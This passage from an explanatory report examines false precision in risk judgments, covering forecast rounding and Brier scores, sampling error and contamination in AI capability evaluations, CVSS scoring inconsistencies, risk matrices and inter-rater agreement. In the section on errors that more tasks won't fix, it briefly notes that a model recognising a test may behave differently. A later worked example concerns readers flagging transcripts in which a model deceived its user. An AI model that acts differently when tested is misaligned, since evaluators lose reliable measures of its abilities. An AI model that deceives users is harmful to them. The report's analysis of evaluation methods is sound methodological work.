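where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all their forecasts, and lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's own version adds up the errors for both outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2.)

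Suppose a forecaster gave a 60% chance that Bashar al-Assad would lose the presidency of Syria by the end of 2018. If Assad had lost it, the score would have been (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. He was still president, so the score was (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. An average over hundreds of forecasts is much better evidence of the forecaster's skill than one such score, because the forecaster may have been unlucky once.

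### What rounding should cost

Suppose an event has probability p and the forecaster reports r. The event happens with probability p, for a score of (1 − r)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − p, for a score of r². The expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and no forecaster who knows only p can avoid it. The second is the penalty for reporting r instead of p. It is zero only if r equals p, so forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating or hedging.

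We can use the same formula to calculate how much rounding worsens a forecaster's score. A calibrated forecaster who gives events a 90% chance has an expected score of 0.09. If the scale has only two levels, "unlikely" and "likely", and we read "likely" as the midpoint of its range, 75%, the expected score rises by 0.0225, making it 25% worse. With three equal levels, the 90% becomes 83.3% and the score is 5% worse. With seven, it becomes 92.9% and the score is about 1% worse.

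Suppose the forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and each level covers a range of width w. Within a level, the difference between a forecast and the midpoint varies evenly from −w/2 to w/2. The average loss from rounding is the average square of this difference, which is w²/12. Without rounding, this forecaster's average expected score is 1/6, or about 0.167.

| Number of equal levels | Average added to the Brier score | Increase over 0.167 |
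|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.021 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0.009 | 5.6% |
| 7 | 0.002 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.000008 | 0.005% |

The loss is proportional to the square of the category width, so doubling the number of levels removes three quarters of it. Going from two levels to three reduces the loss by more than six times as much as going from seven to a hundred.

All of this assumes the forecaster is calibrated. If they aren't, rounding can improve their forecasts. Suppose that events they call 98% likely happen only 90% of the time. Rounding 98% down to 92.9% brings the forecast closer to the truth, and the expected score falls by about 0.006.

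Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, worked out the general case for weather forecasts. If we replace every forecast in a level with the average forecast in that level, one can write the resulting loss as

v(2b − 1)

where v is the variance of the forecasts within the level, and b is how many percentage points the actual frequency rises for each extra point of forecast. For a calibrated forecaster b is 1, so the loss is v, which is w²/12 if the forecasts are evenly spread. If the differences within a level are pure noise, b is 0 and rounding improves the score by v. The break-even point is b = ½. In other words, the finer numbers are worth keeping if events with a forecast of 80% happen at least five percentage points more often than events with a forecast of 70%. This gives the complaint about false precision a form that people can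 test, provided they have enough forecasts and outcomes.

The paper's example uses 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea at points along the equator in the Pacific would be warmer than usual. Sorting them into very few levels made their Brier score up to 25% worse, so the lost detail was informative. But the forecasts came from seven computer models of the ocean and atmosphere, and human judgment might not be as fine-grained.

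### 888,328 forecasts about world politics

Many foreign-policy analysts have assumed that rounding a probability to a word loses no meaningful information. They argue that world politics is so complicated that a number such as 63% adds only arbitrary detail to a word such as "likely". In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption with data from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency.

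The data cover 1,832 people who made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015. The questions included whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date and whether China's growth would exceed a certain rate in a given quarter. The forecasters answered with percentages. The project randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, and to receive either an hour of training in probability or none. Each year it named the top 2% "superforecasters".

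Friedman and colleagues then rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its level, using four scales based on the language of intelligence reports. One scale has two levels and reflects phrases such as "we assess", which mean only that a statement is probably true. Another has three levels, for low, moderate and high confidence. The other two have seven levels each, one with equal bands and one with the unequal bands that official US guidelines assign to words such as "remote" and "likely".

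Forecasts on the same question are not independent, especially when one person keeps updating an answer. The study therefore averaged each group's Brier scores on each question, before and after rounding, and recorded the percentage change. For example, if a group's score on a question went from 0.160 to 0.200, the loss was 25%. The table gives the mean loss across questions, followed by the median.

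| Group | Two levels | Three levels | Seven equal levels | Seven official bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 31.4% / 22.1% | 11.8% / 7.3% | 1.9% / 1.2% | 0.7% / 0.9% |
| Untrained individuals | 15.0% / 9.9% | 5.9% / 3.6% | 0.5% / 0.2% | 0.5% / 0.6% |
| Trained groups | 48.6% / 30.1% | 17.8% / 11.0% | 3.3% / 2.4% | 0.8% / 0.9% |
| Superforecasters | 562.0% / 141.7% | 236.1% / 54.7% | 40.4% / 10.2% | 6.1% / 1.7% |

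Every number in the table is positive, so the extra detail had some value, contrary to what the sceptics thought. But for most people, a scale with seven levels keeps nearly all of the useful detail. Replacing the percentages with the seven official bands would have reduced the accuracy of the average forecast by less than 1%, compared with 12% for three levels and 31% for two.

The losses for two and three levels are more than twice what the formula predicts for evenly spread forecasts. One reason is that real forecasts cluster at the ends of the scale, with 19% at exactly 0% or 100%. Rounding a forecast of 0% to 25% is the largest change a two-level scale can make.

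### Why the superforecasters' losses look so large

The 562% figure is not the increase in the superforecasters' average score. That average was 0.093 before rounding, so a 562% increase would bring it to about 0.6. On a scale with two levels, every forecast becomes either 25% or 75%, so even someone who was wrong every time would score only 0.5625.

The figure is an average of percentage changes, which can be very large when the original score is very small. Suppose a group gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen. The score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, an increase of more than 15,000%. If the group had said 40%, the score would have been 0.16, and the same rounding would have reduced it by 61%. Superforecasters were often confident and right, and on half of the questions their score was 0.032 or lower. A few very easy questions can therefore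 raise the mean far above the median, which is why the study reports both.

The median of 142% is a better guide to a typical question, and it is still a large loss. For a calibrated forecaster, rounding to two levels adds at most 0.0625 to the expected score. If superforecasters were well calibrated, rounding would have raised their average from 0.093 to 0.156 at worst, about the same as the average of 0.153 for all forecasters before rounding. A two-level scale could therefore erase the best forecasters' whole advantage over everybody else, but it wouldn't make their scores six times worse.

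It makes sense that good forecasters lose more information when their numbers are rounded. An untrained person who says 85% rather than 75% is partly guessing, so little is lost when both become "likely". This makes it hard to choose a single scale for a whole organisation, because a scale that fits the average assessor discards the most information from the best ones.

### Where to put the levels

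Superforecasters lost 40% on average with seven equal levels and only 6% with the seven official bands. Both scales have seven levels, so the difference must come from where the boundaries are.

The lowest of seven equal levels runs from 0 to 14%, with a midpoint of about 7%. A calibrated forecaster who says 2% has an expected score of 0.0196, and rounding to 7% makes it about 13% worse. The lowest official band runs from 1% to 5%, and rounding 2% to its midpoint of 3% makes the expected score only 0.5% worse. The official scale has narrow bands at both ends and wide bands for "unlikely" and "likely". According to Friedman and colleagues, the official bands make a majority of forecasts slightly less accurate than equal levels do, but reduce the average loss by avoiding the worst errors.

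The study's breakdown by probability supports the same conclusion. When forecasts were rounded to seven equal levels, superforecasters lost 86% on average (32% at the median) in the lowest and highest levels, but less than 2% near 50%. A scale for good assessors should therefore have its finest divisions near 0% and 100%.

Across all forecasters, rounding made the most extreme forecasts 3.4% worse on average but 0.5% better at the median. Under a different scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved both the average and the median score. Many ordinary forecasters who answered 1% or 99% were overconfident, and a coarser scale limited how much this hurt their scores.

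Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many levels each person could use, by finding the smallest number at which rounding caused no detectable loss. The average for superforecasters was 11.3. The study's simplest regression implies between three and four for a man of average age and skill who was not a superforecaster. This is probably an underestimate, because small losses are hard to detect in people who made few forecasts. The hour of training added about two thirds of a level and working in a team added about half, while education and numeracy made no measurable difference. An organisation that wants finer judgments may therefore gain more by giving its assessors training and practice than by hiring mathematicians.

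### How far the results carry over

The forecasters were volunteers keen enough to make at least 25 predictions in a year. Professional assessors might do better because they have more training and practice, or worse because nobody usually scores their judgments.

Forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed. The losses were similar for shorter and longer horizons in the data, but the study doesn't show whether this holds for forecasts of events several years away. Some of the most important judgments about AI cover periods that long, such as how likely a model with certain abilities is to contribute to a major attack during its lifetime.

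The tournament's organisers also wrote every question so that a judge could later settle it. Few judgments in an AI evaluation can be settled this way. If OpenAI's advisers had put the chance that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold at 80%, no later event would have shown clearly whether they were right, because the threshold's wording leaves so much to judgment. Without outcomes, nobody can calculate a Brier score or check whether assessors' finer distinctions are real. Assessors could build a track record on related questions that can be settled, such as whether the next model will solve more than half of a given set of hacking tasks.

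Finally, all the forecasters gave numbers, which the researchers then rounded, and none were randomly assigned to answer in words. Someone who has to choose between seven words from the start might think about the question differently, and readers might not take the word to mean the midpoint of its band. The researchers defend their design on the grounds that one can't score a phrase like "high confidence" without first deciding what number it stands for. This limitation matters less for AI developers, who also start with numbers and round them afterwards, but their numbers are mostly success rates, so the percentages in the table don't apply directly.

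### One per cent and five per cent

Reporting probabilities of 1% and 5% with the same word barely worsens the expected Brier score. If an assessor believes the chance of a catastrophe is 1% and the report gives 3%, the midpoint of the lowest official band, the expected score rises by only 0.0004. It rises by the same amount if the assessor believes the chance is 5%.

Rounding a probability to a category can lose a lot of the information needed to decide what to do about a catastrophe. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity. If the event would kill 10,000 people, a 1% chance means 100 expected deaths and a 5% chance means 500. A precaution may be justified at 5% but not at 1%, and someone who reads only "remote" can't tell which probability was meant. Seven equal levels lose even more information, because 0.1% and 10% fall in the same level even though the expected harm differs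 by a factor of a hundred.

A scale for rare disasters could instead space its levels by ratio. If the top of each band were three times the bottom, as in 0.1% to 0.3% or 1% to 3%, seven bands would cover about 0.05% to 100%. This scale would be poor for everyday forecasting, because everything above 33% would share a band, but it would separate the small probabilities that matter most when the harm is extreme.

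It is much less certain that anyone can make these distinctions reliably. The tournament showed that superforecasters' small probabilities contained real information, but it provides very little evidence about probabilities below 1%. When Friedman and colleagues applied the harsher scoring rule, they had to change every forecast of 0% to 1%, because the rule gives an infinite penalty when an event forecast at 0% happens. Checking such small probabilities also takes a lot of data. Out of 1,000 events, an assessor who says 0.1% expects one to happen and an assessor who says 0.3% expects three, and luck could easily make the less accurate assessor look better. Assessors therefore have the least evidence that they can use the finer scale for the judgments where it is most valuable.

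### Splitting a test score in two

Statisticians have studied a closely related loss, which occurs when researchers divide a continuous measurement into "high" and "low" before looking for a relationship with something else. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, showed that if both quantities follow a normal distribution, the split multiplies their correlation by

h / √(s(1 − s))

where s is the share of cases above the cut and h is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. For a cut at the median, s is 0.5 and h is 0.399, so the correlation falls to about 0.80 of its true size. For a cut one standard deviation above the average, which only 16% of cases exceed, it falls to 0.66. Cohen thought that the losses might be somewhat smaller in real data, which are never exactly normal.

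A split at the median treats a case at the 49th percentile the same as one at the 1st, but differently from one at the 51st.

MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, illustrate the effect with 50 simulated cases. A median split reduced the correlation from 0.30 to 0.21, and it was no longer statistically significant. They calculate that such a split reduces a study's chance of detecting a relationship about as much as discarding 36% of the cases.

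Here too, using a few more categories avoids most of the information loss. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, advise medical researchers to keep measurements continuous, but add that with four or five groups the loss "can be quite small".

Suppose researchers want to know whether models that score higher on a biology test also give novices more help in a real laboratory, and that the true correlation is 0.30. By Cohen's figures, they would need 84 models for an 80% chance of detecting it. They would need 133 if they knew only which models were above the median, and about 190 if they knew only which were more than one standard deviation above average. A threshold such as Critical, which few models have reached, is closer to this last case. There are fewer than 84 leading models to study, so it would be very hard to find out from labels alone whether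 the tests predict anything that matters. The researchers would do far better with the original scores, where developers publish them.

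## When does a precise number claim more than the evidence supports?

Publishing the original scores helps only if their digits reflect something about the model. The decimals in GPT-6 Astra's 78.05% on OpenAI's debugging test come from dividing 32 by 41. With a different 41 bugs of the same kind, the model might well have scored 65% or 85%.

### How far luck could move a score of 62

Take the model that solved 62 of 100 hacking tasks, whose developer requires stronger safeguards at 60. The developer has no special interest in these 100 tasks. It wants to know what share of all such tasks the model would solve, which we can call the true rate. If the tasks are a random sample and independent of each other, the standard error of an observed rate p on n tasks is

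√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error here is about 4.9 percentage points. The observed rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, so the margin is about 9.5 points either way. The Wilson interval, which works better on small samples, gives a 95% range of 52% to 71%.

This range includes the threshold, and the probability that the true rate is above 60% depends on what we believed before the test. If we considered every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely (a "flat prior"), the probability is about 65%. The verdict "at or above the threshold" therefore has about one chance in three of being wrong about the model's ability, and so does "4 out of 5". The category also claims more than the developer knows, even though it is less precise than the number. The developer can avoid this by defining the threshold as 60 of these particular tasks, which makes the verdict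 true by definition but less interesting.

A larger test reduces the margin slowly. To get it down to two points, the developer would need about 2,300 tasks.

The usual formula can also get the range itself wrong on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that 95% ranges based on the central limit theorem, the standard justification for the formula above, contained the true rate less than 95% of the time when tests had fewer than a few hundred tasks. If a model solves 20 tasks out of 20, the formula gives a margin of zero, which would mean the model never fails. The Wilson interval gives 84% to 100% for that result, and about 11% to 60% for the three successes in ten that the UK AI Security Institute reported for Claude Mythos Preview.

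### Related tasks and repeated runs

Test tasks often come in groups. Five hacking tasks might involve the same piece of software, and a model that understands the software will tend to solve all five. If each group has m tasks and the correlation between results in the same group is ρ, a test with n tasks is about as informative as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose the 100 tasks come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5. The formula gives 100/3, or about 33 independent tasks. The margin grows to about 16 points, and the chance that the true rate is above 60% falls to about 57%, which is not much better than a coin toss.

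Running the same tasks again creates a similar problem. If the model attempts each of the 100 tasks ten times, a tester who treats the 1,000 results as independent will calculate a margin of three points. But if the model always solves some of the tasks and never solves the others, the repeats add no information about its true rate, and the margin is still 9.5 points. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software package for these calculations, cites a gap of this size from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024): standard errors that allow for clustering can be more than three times as large as those people usually report.

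Repeated runs instead measure how reliably the model solves these particular tasks. Mythos Preview made all ten attempts on one simulated network, so even the range of 11% to 60% applies only to that network. Testers can also vary the wording of the prompt. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) assumes each wording has its own success rate, drawn from a common distribution, and uses a small number of runs to estimate how much performance depends on the wording.

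*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) criticizes the status quo in AI evaluation, which is to report no uncertainty or to run statistics directly on the scores of model judges (language models that grade another model's output). The second practice produces an error range, but that range is calculated as if the judge's scores were all correct.

### Errors that more tasks won't fix

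Adding tasks to a test reduces sampling error but doesn't correct a flaw that affects every task. A developer could run 10,000 tasks with poorly written prompts and get a wrong score with a very narrow confidence interval.

Weak capability elicitation makes scores too low. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this error. They place a model's true danger on a single scale and take the testers' estimate to be the highest level at which any test detects the ability. They assume that testers can miss an ability but never credit a model with one it lacks. In the simplest case, where the tests are equally sensitive all along the scale, the chance of noticing that a model has crossed a threshold is

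1 − e^(−kd)

where d is how far the model is past the threshold and k is the sensitivity of the tests. Suppose k is 0.7. Testers would then notice a model one point past the threshold about 50% of the time, a model two points past it 75% of the time and a model three points past it 88% of the time. Their estimate would be about 1.4 points too low on average. Nobody knows the real value of k, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate. But under their assumptions the error always has the same direction, and testers are most likely to miss a crossing when the model has only just crossed.

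Contaminated tasks can make scores too high. Suppose ten of the 100 hacking tasks had leaked into the model's training data, and it solved all ten from memory. It solved 52 of the other 90, or 58%, which is below the threshold. The effect can be much larger, and may explain much of Astra's drop from 100% to 39% on newer browser flaws. Testers should rule out contamination before they call a result a lower bound. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently, which can bias results about both its behaviour and its abilities.

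The gap between a test and real-world harm is usually larger still. Suppose a developer forecasts the number of successful AI-assisted attacks in a year by multiplying the success rate by the number of attempts. The sampling range for the success rate, 52% to 71%, spans a factor of 1.4. If experts' estimates of the number of attempts range from 10 to 1,000, they span a factor of 100, so changing the success rate from 62% to 65% makes almost no difference to the forecast. The extra digit is more useful for comparing two models on the same tasks, because that comparison doesn't depend on the number of attempts.

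### Decimals made out of categories

Other precise-looking scores start as categories rather than counts, and someone converts the categories to numbers and combines them. One closely studied example is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which companies use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

An assessor answers eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network and whether a user has to do something first. Each question has two to four answers. A formula weights each answer and combines the weights into a score from 0.0 to 10.0. The score then becomes a category again: None for zero, Low up to 3.9, Medium up to 6.9, High up to 8.9 and Critical from 9.0.

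The weights in the CVSS formula are less scientific than they look. According to the CVSS specification, as quoted on the personal blog dotat.at, the system's maintainers began by sorting real flaws into severity groups such as "low" and "medium". The blogger objects that the formula adds together a number for how easy a flaw is to exploit and a number for how much damage it does, which is "like adding miles to minutes".

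*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, by Mell, Spring and colleagues, supports the formula to some extent. It compared the formula with the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS and found a close but not perfect match, according to the summary by NIST, the US standards agency, which published the work. But this shows only that the formula reproduces expert opinion, and the CVSS specification allows an error of 0.5 points, five times the smallest step on the scale.

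*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score common types of security flaw. One was a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that an attacker exploits by getting someone to open a malicious PDF. About 60% of the assessors called this a local attack, because the faulty program runs on the victim's own computer. The other 40% called it a network attack, because the file usually arrives over the internet. They also split about 60 to 40 on "scope", which is whether the flaw affects anything beyond the security boundary of the faulty program. One participant wrote of this, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses."

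Suppose the assessors agreed on everything else: the attack is easy, requires no special privileges, depends on a user opening the file and does serious damage of every kind. The official formula would then give these scores.

| Attack | Scope | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Unchanged | 7.8 | High |
| Local | Changed | 8.6 | High |
| Network | Unchanged | 8.8 | High |
| Network | Changed | 9.6 | Critical |

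This flaw scores 7.8 or 8.6 depending only on one question, which assessors answer almost at random. Someone comparing two flaws with those scores would naturally conclude that the second is somewhat worse. If assessors' answers to the two disputed questions were independent, about one assessor in six would call the flaw Critical and the rest would call it High.

Assessors also rated the same flaw differently at different times. Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed the severity of at least one. In total, they changed 51 of 118 ratings. Some of these changes must have come from the choice of material, since Wunder and colleagues deliberately picked questions that experienced users found troublesome and gave participants only short descriptions of the flaws. But the participants were working professionals rating common kinds of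 flaw, and years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how well they did.

One participant chose a plainly wrong answer about the attack because the CVSS score would otherwise have seemed too high. Another called CVSS a "veneer of objectivity" over the scorer's own opinion. Most participants still found it useful, partly because it gives people in different companies a common way to talk about severity. That is a reasonable argument for using the CVSS questions, but it doesn't justify reporting the score to a decimal place.

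### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

Risk managers often rate a hazard's likelihood and severity separately, then combine the ratings in a grid called a risk matrix. Some multiply the two ratings. Suppose likelihood 2 means 1% to 10% and likelihood 3 means more than 10%, while severity 3 means 100 to 1,000 deaths and severity 4 means 1,000 to 10,000. A hazard with a 50% chance of killing 500 people scores 3 × 3 = 9, and one with a 5% chance of killing 8,000 scores 2 × 4 = 8. The expected deaths are 250 and 400, so the scores put the hazards in the wrong order. The ratings are ordinal, and multiplying them assumes that a step from 2 to 3 means the same on both scales.

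Risk matrices can mislead even when no scores are multiplied. In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox proved that a matrix can rank a larger risk below a smaller one. He also proved that if likely hazards tend to be mild and severe hazards tend to be unlikely, a matrix can do worse than ranking hazards at random. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains the proof, calls the result "seriously counter-intuitive".

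Suppose a matrix divides likelihood at 50% and severity at 500 deaths. A hazard is Low if it is below both lines, Medium if above only one, and High if above both.

| Hazard | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 350 | 140 | Low |
| B | 65% | 100 | 65 | Medium |
| C | 10% | 650 | 65 | Medium |

Hazard A has more than twice the expected deaths of either of the others but gets the lowest rating. Its values are moderately high on both scales, but the rating depends only on whether each value crosses a cutoff. For all three hazards, the chance in percentage points plus a tenth of the number of deaths equals 75. Whenever the matrix gives different ratings to two hazards that follow this pattern, it puts them in the wrong order, so ranking them by coin toss would be more accurate.

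Few real sets of hazards would suit the matrix this badly, but severe events are often rarer than mild ones, as with cyberattacks. The matrix has only two levels on each side, so excessive detail isn't causing the errors. More levels, or bands that grow by a constant ratio, would make the errors fewer and smaller. If assessors have usable estimates of probability and severity, they can avoid the problem altogether by multiplying them instead of using the matrix.

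### The illusion of rigour

Many intelligence analysts instead object to numbers because of how people will react to them. A note on terminology in the National Intelligence Council's *The Iraq Estimate*, the US intelligence agencies' January 2007 assessment of whether Iraq would remain stable, says that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Mark Lowenthal, in a leading textbook on intelligence, warns that numbers convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". The Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts in 2015 that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages in its products".

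A jury is not supposed to convict someone merely because guilt is probable; it should also have reliable evidence. Similarly, if a raid's estimated 65% chance of success is little more than a guess, a president might reasonably want a higher chance before ordering it. If the number makes the guess look like a measurement, the president may act too soon.

Defenders of the view that numbers create an illusion of rigour rarely tested it. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) did so in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, running two experiments with 407 national security officials and about 3,000 members of the public. Most of the officials were US military officers at about the rank of colonel, and the rest were foreign officers and civilians from US national security agencies. (Friedman also led the study of 888,328 forecasts.) If the view is right, people who read numbers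 should be more willing to approve risky actions, react more strongly to both good and bad news, or be less interested in waiting for more information.

### Officials reading numbers

In the first experiment, participants read about three possible operations: a hostage rescue in Syria, a drone strike, and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Each operation had an optimistic, a neutral and a pessimistic version. Some participants, chosen at random, read probabilities in words such as "likely", and the others read percentages such as 65%. Both groups learned that the estimates were subjective and based on incomplete information. They then rated their support for acting, and for waiting to learn more, on seven-point scales. Friedman and his co-authors recruited the members of the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and gave a second group of officials only the neutral version of the hostage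 rescue.

| Participants | Operations | Change in support when probabilities were numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | All three | −0.10, easily due to chance |
| 199 other officials | Hostage rescue, neutral version | −0.81 |
| 1,458 members of the public | All three | −0.45 |

None of the groups became more willing to act when they read numbers. In the larger group of officials, numbers had no clear effect overall, though support for the neutral hostage rescue fell by 0.92 points, close to the result in the other group. The 199 officials were also more willing to wait for information when they read numbers, averaging 4.11 compared with 3.14 without them. Numbers did not make good prospects look better and bad ones look worse, since the largest drops came in the neutral versions.

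Friedman and colleagues conclude that the results "roundly contradict" the illusion-of-rigour argument. This may be too strong, because the words and the percentages might not have meant the same thing to the participants. The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into seven equal bands, one for each phrase, and converted each phrase to roughly the middle of its band, so "unlikely" became 35%. But in an earlier review of how people interpret such phrases, which the researchers use for another purpose in the same paper, "unlikely" meant about 16%. Participants who read that the rescue was "unlikely" to harm civilians may therefore have imagined less than half the risk that was given to those who saw a percentage.

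The chance of success shifts in the same direction. In the numerical version, there was a 65% chance that the hostages were in the compound and an 80% chance of rescuing them if they were, or 52% overall. With the typical meanings from the review, "likely" and "very likely" would give 69% and 85%, or 59% overall. Participants who read numbers might have been more cautious because the mission looked worse. This difference could also have hidden a small illusion of rigour that made them less cautious. A cleaner experiment would first ask people what the phrases mean to them, then use those percentages in the numerical version.

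The experiment still counts against the objection, because an effect strong enough to justify banning percentages should have shown up somewhere. It also shows that vague words have their own effects on decisions.

### Officials giving numbers

The second experiment was about people who make estimates, and its results support part of the objection. The same 208 officials and 1,561 members of the public answered 35 questions about world affairs. Most had answers the researchers could already check, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Some participants had to answer with one of the seven phrases and others with a percentage.

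The people who used percentages were less accurate than those who used phrases. Their Brier scores were 14% worse among officials and 11% worse among the public. The researchers had to assign a number to each phrase to compare the groups, but the percentage group did worse under every conversion they tried, with the gap in Brier scores among officials ranging from 6% to 14%.

Overconfidence statistically accounted for the whole loss of accuracy among officials who answered in numbers. Their answers were on average 26 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for officials who answered in words. Someone who is almost sure can easily write 95% or 100%, whereas a phrase such as "very likely" leaves more room for doubt.

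The researchers had also grouped the percentages into the same seven levels before scoring them, so random differences between, say, 62% and 64% could not have hurt the numerical group. That group did worse because its members used the ends of the scale too often, not because they gave excess digits. The grouping also kept them from gaining anything by making finer distinctions, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a good assessor's extra detail would make up for the loss.

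Most of the gap came from the least accurate officials. Leaving out the bottom quarter reduced it from 14% to 5%, and officials who did better than the median showed no clear gap. Friedman and colleagues suspect that training would remove much of the problem, since an hour of it improved forecasts in the tournament described earlier. On balance they favour numbers, but they warn that precision has drawbacks.

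For AI developers, this result applies more to judgments than to test scores. A developer calculates a test score such as 62% by counting successes, so overconfidence doesn't affect it. But if the developer asked its advisers for the probability that a model could help a novice build a weapon, they would be tempted to give extreme answers, much as the officials were.

### Fewer levels or a stated range?

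A stated range handles sampling error better than a coarse scale, where one more success near a boundary can change the result from "3 out of 5" to "4 out of 5". A developer that needs categories can derive them from the range. Suppose it wants to be at least 95% sure which side of the 60% line a model is on before classifying it. With 100 independent tasks and a flat prior, it would call a model "above" at 69 or more successes, "below" at 51 or fewer, and "too close to call" from 52 to 68. If the tasks came in the groups of five described earlier, the middle zone would stretch from about 46 to 74. This scale has only three levels, but it doesn't overstate what the developer knows. The developer can also decide in advance to apply the stronger safeguards to any model in the middle zone.

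When a score comes from arithmetic on categories, it makes more sense to leave the categories as they are than to add an error range, because a range around a meaningless average is also meaningless. *Representing Information*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, describes an alternative to CVSS that does this. Assessors give qualitative answers, which lead directly to a decision with "no (unjustified) shifts to quantitative calculations". This removes the spurious decimals, though assessors could still disagree about the answers, as they did about Acrobat.

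Whether to express personal probabilities as numbers or phrases depends on the assessors. A scale of seven phrases protects an organisation from its most overconfident members, but the forecasting tournament showed that it also discards information from the best ones. Weak evidence is not in itself a reason to prefer words. An appendix to the CIA's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* separates probability from confidence and argues that there is "no reason not to be explicit about probabilities, even with low confidence". An adviser can say "about 20%, and I could easily be persuaded that it is 5% or 40%", which is more honest than either "20%" or "unlikely".

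Weak elicitation and contamination are the hardest errors to report. A coarser scale would hide them, and the standard formulas leave them out. Developers can roughly estimate their size by having a second team test the same model with different tools, or by writing new tasks. If a better team raises the score from 62 to 80, the 18-point gap is a more realistic guide to the uncertainty than the sampling margin of 9.5. Until someone has tried this, a developer that reports "62%, with a range of 52% to 71%" should add that the range covers only uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Otherwise readers may take it as the range of what the model can do, which would be another case of false precision.

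## Do assessors agree more when a scale has fewer levels?

Professionals who scored the same flaw in Adobe Acrobat gave different answers. A coarser scale would leave them fewer ways to disagree, but whether it would make their judgments more reliable depends on how we measure agreement. As a scale gets coarser, one common measure goes up while others often go down.

The problem arises whenever someone has to judge a result instead of counting successes. For example, people read transcripts to decide whether a model deceived its user, and developers also use model judges for this.

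### Five measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two assessors give the same score. It is easy to understand but does not correct for chance agreement. Two assessors who each tossed a coin to decide whether to flag a transcript would agree about half the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck and suits categorical scores from two assessors. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which uses it to compare model judges with human ones, gives the formula as

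κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement we would expect if both assessors used each score as often as they did, but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Values near 1 are rare for difficult judgments. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated how well people handled conflict and managed projects in conversation, and reached a kappa of only 0.45 to 0.64 after several rounds of calibration.

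Kappa counts every disagreement equally, so on a five-point scale 4 against 5 is as bad as 1 against 5. Weighted kappa suits ordinal scores better because it penalizes larger gaps more:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

The penalty is usually the square of the gap between two scores, so 4 against 5 gets a penalty of 1 and 1 against 5 gets a penalty of 16. Squaring the gap treats the steps as equal, which Stevens would have questioned. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) used the squared penalty to compare several models with human graders of student essays. The values ranged from −0.04 to 0.02, so the models agreed with the graders no more than expected by chance.

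Krippendorff's alpha has the same structure, but it works with any number of assessors and with missing scores. The user chooses a penalty for disagreement that fits the kind of score. For categories, all differences count equally. For ranks, the penalty depends on how many of the scores lie between the two. For continuous scores, it is the squared difference. Researchers often treat 0.80 as the threshold for good reliability, as *RECOM* (2026) did for three model judges of answers to Reddit questions.

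The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) suits continuous scores when the same assessors rate the same items. It divides the variation in scores into real differences between items, differences in how lenient the assessors are, and noise. For a single assessor,

ICC = V(items) / (V(items) + V(assessors) + V(noise))

where V stands for variance. For the average of a panel of k assessors, the last two terms are divided by k. A large panel's average can therefore be very reliable even if its members often disagree.

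### Ninety per cent agreement on rare findings

Suppose two people read the same 100 transcripts and flag the ones in which a model deceived its user. They agree on 90 of the 100. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Both flag | Only one flags | Neither flags | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reader flags 10 | 5 | 10 | 85 | 82% | 0.44 |
| Each reader flags 50 | 45 | 10 | 45 | 50% | 0.80 |

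Suppose two readers agree on whether to flag 90 of 100 transcripts. If each flags 50, a transcript flagged by one has a 90% chance of being flagged by the other. If each flags only 10, the chance is 50%. In that second case, a third reader who flagged nothing would also agree with each of them on 90 transcripts, but with a kappa of zero.

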